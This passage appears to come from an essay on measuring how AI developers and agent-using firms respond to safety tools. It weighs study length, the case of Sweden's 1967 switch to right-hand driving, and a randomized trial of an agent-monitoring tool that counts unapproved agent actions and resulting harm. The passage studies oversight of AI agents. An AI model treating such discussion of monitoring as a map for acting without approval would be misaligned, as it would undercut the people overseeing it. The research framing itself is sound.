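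The study must last long enough for developers to respond. One that ended in September 2026 would have recorded OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber functions but missed OpenAI's later plans for wider access to its cyber models. Some responses also fade faster than others. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, drivers apparently took more care, and motor insurance claims fell by 40%. Claims returned to normal within six weeks, but deaths took two years to do so. For AI, a study should probably continue until developers have released models they began planning after receiving the tool. But by then, the tool may have spread to the comparison group.

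A test with firms that use AI agents would be easier, because there are thousands of these firms. An AI company could give a better monitoring tool to a random half of its customers that use agents, then compare how many actions each group lets its agents take without approval and how often those actions cause harm. Anthropic already collects data on how often people are involved in agents' actions, so it could measure part of the response without building a new system. However, customers might respond differently from the companies that build the models, which have more to gain from extra capability.
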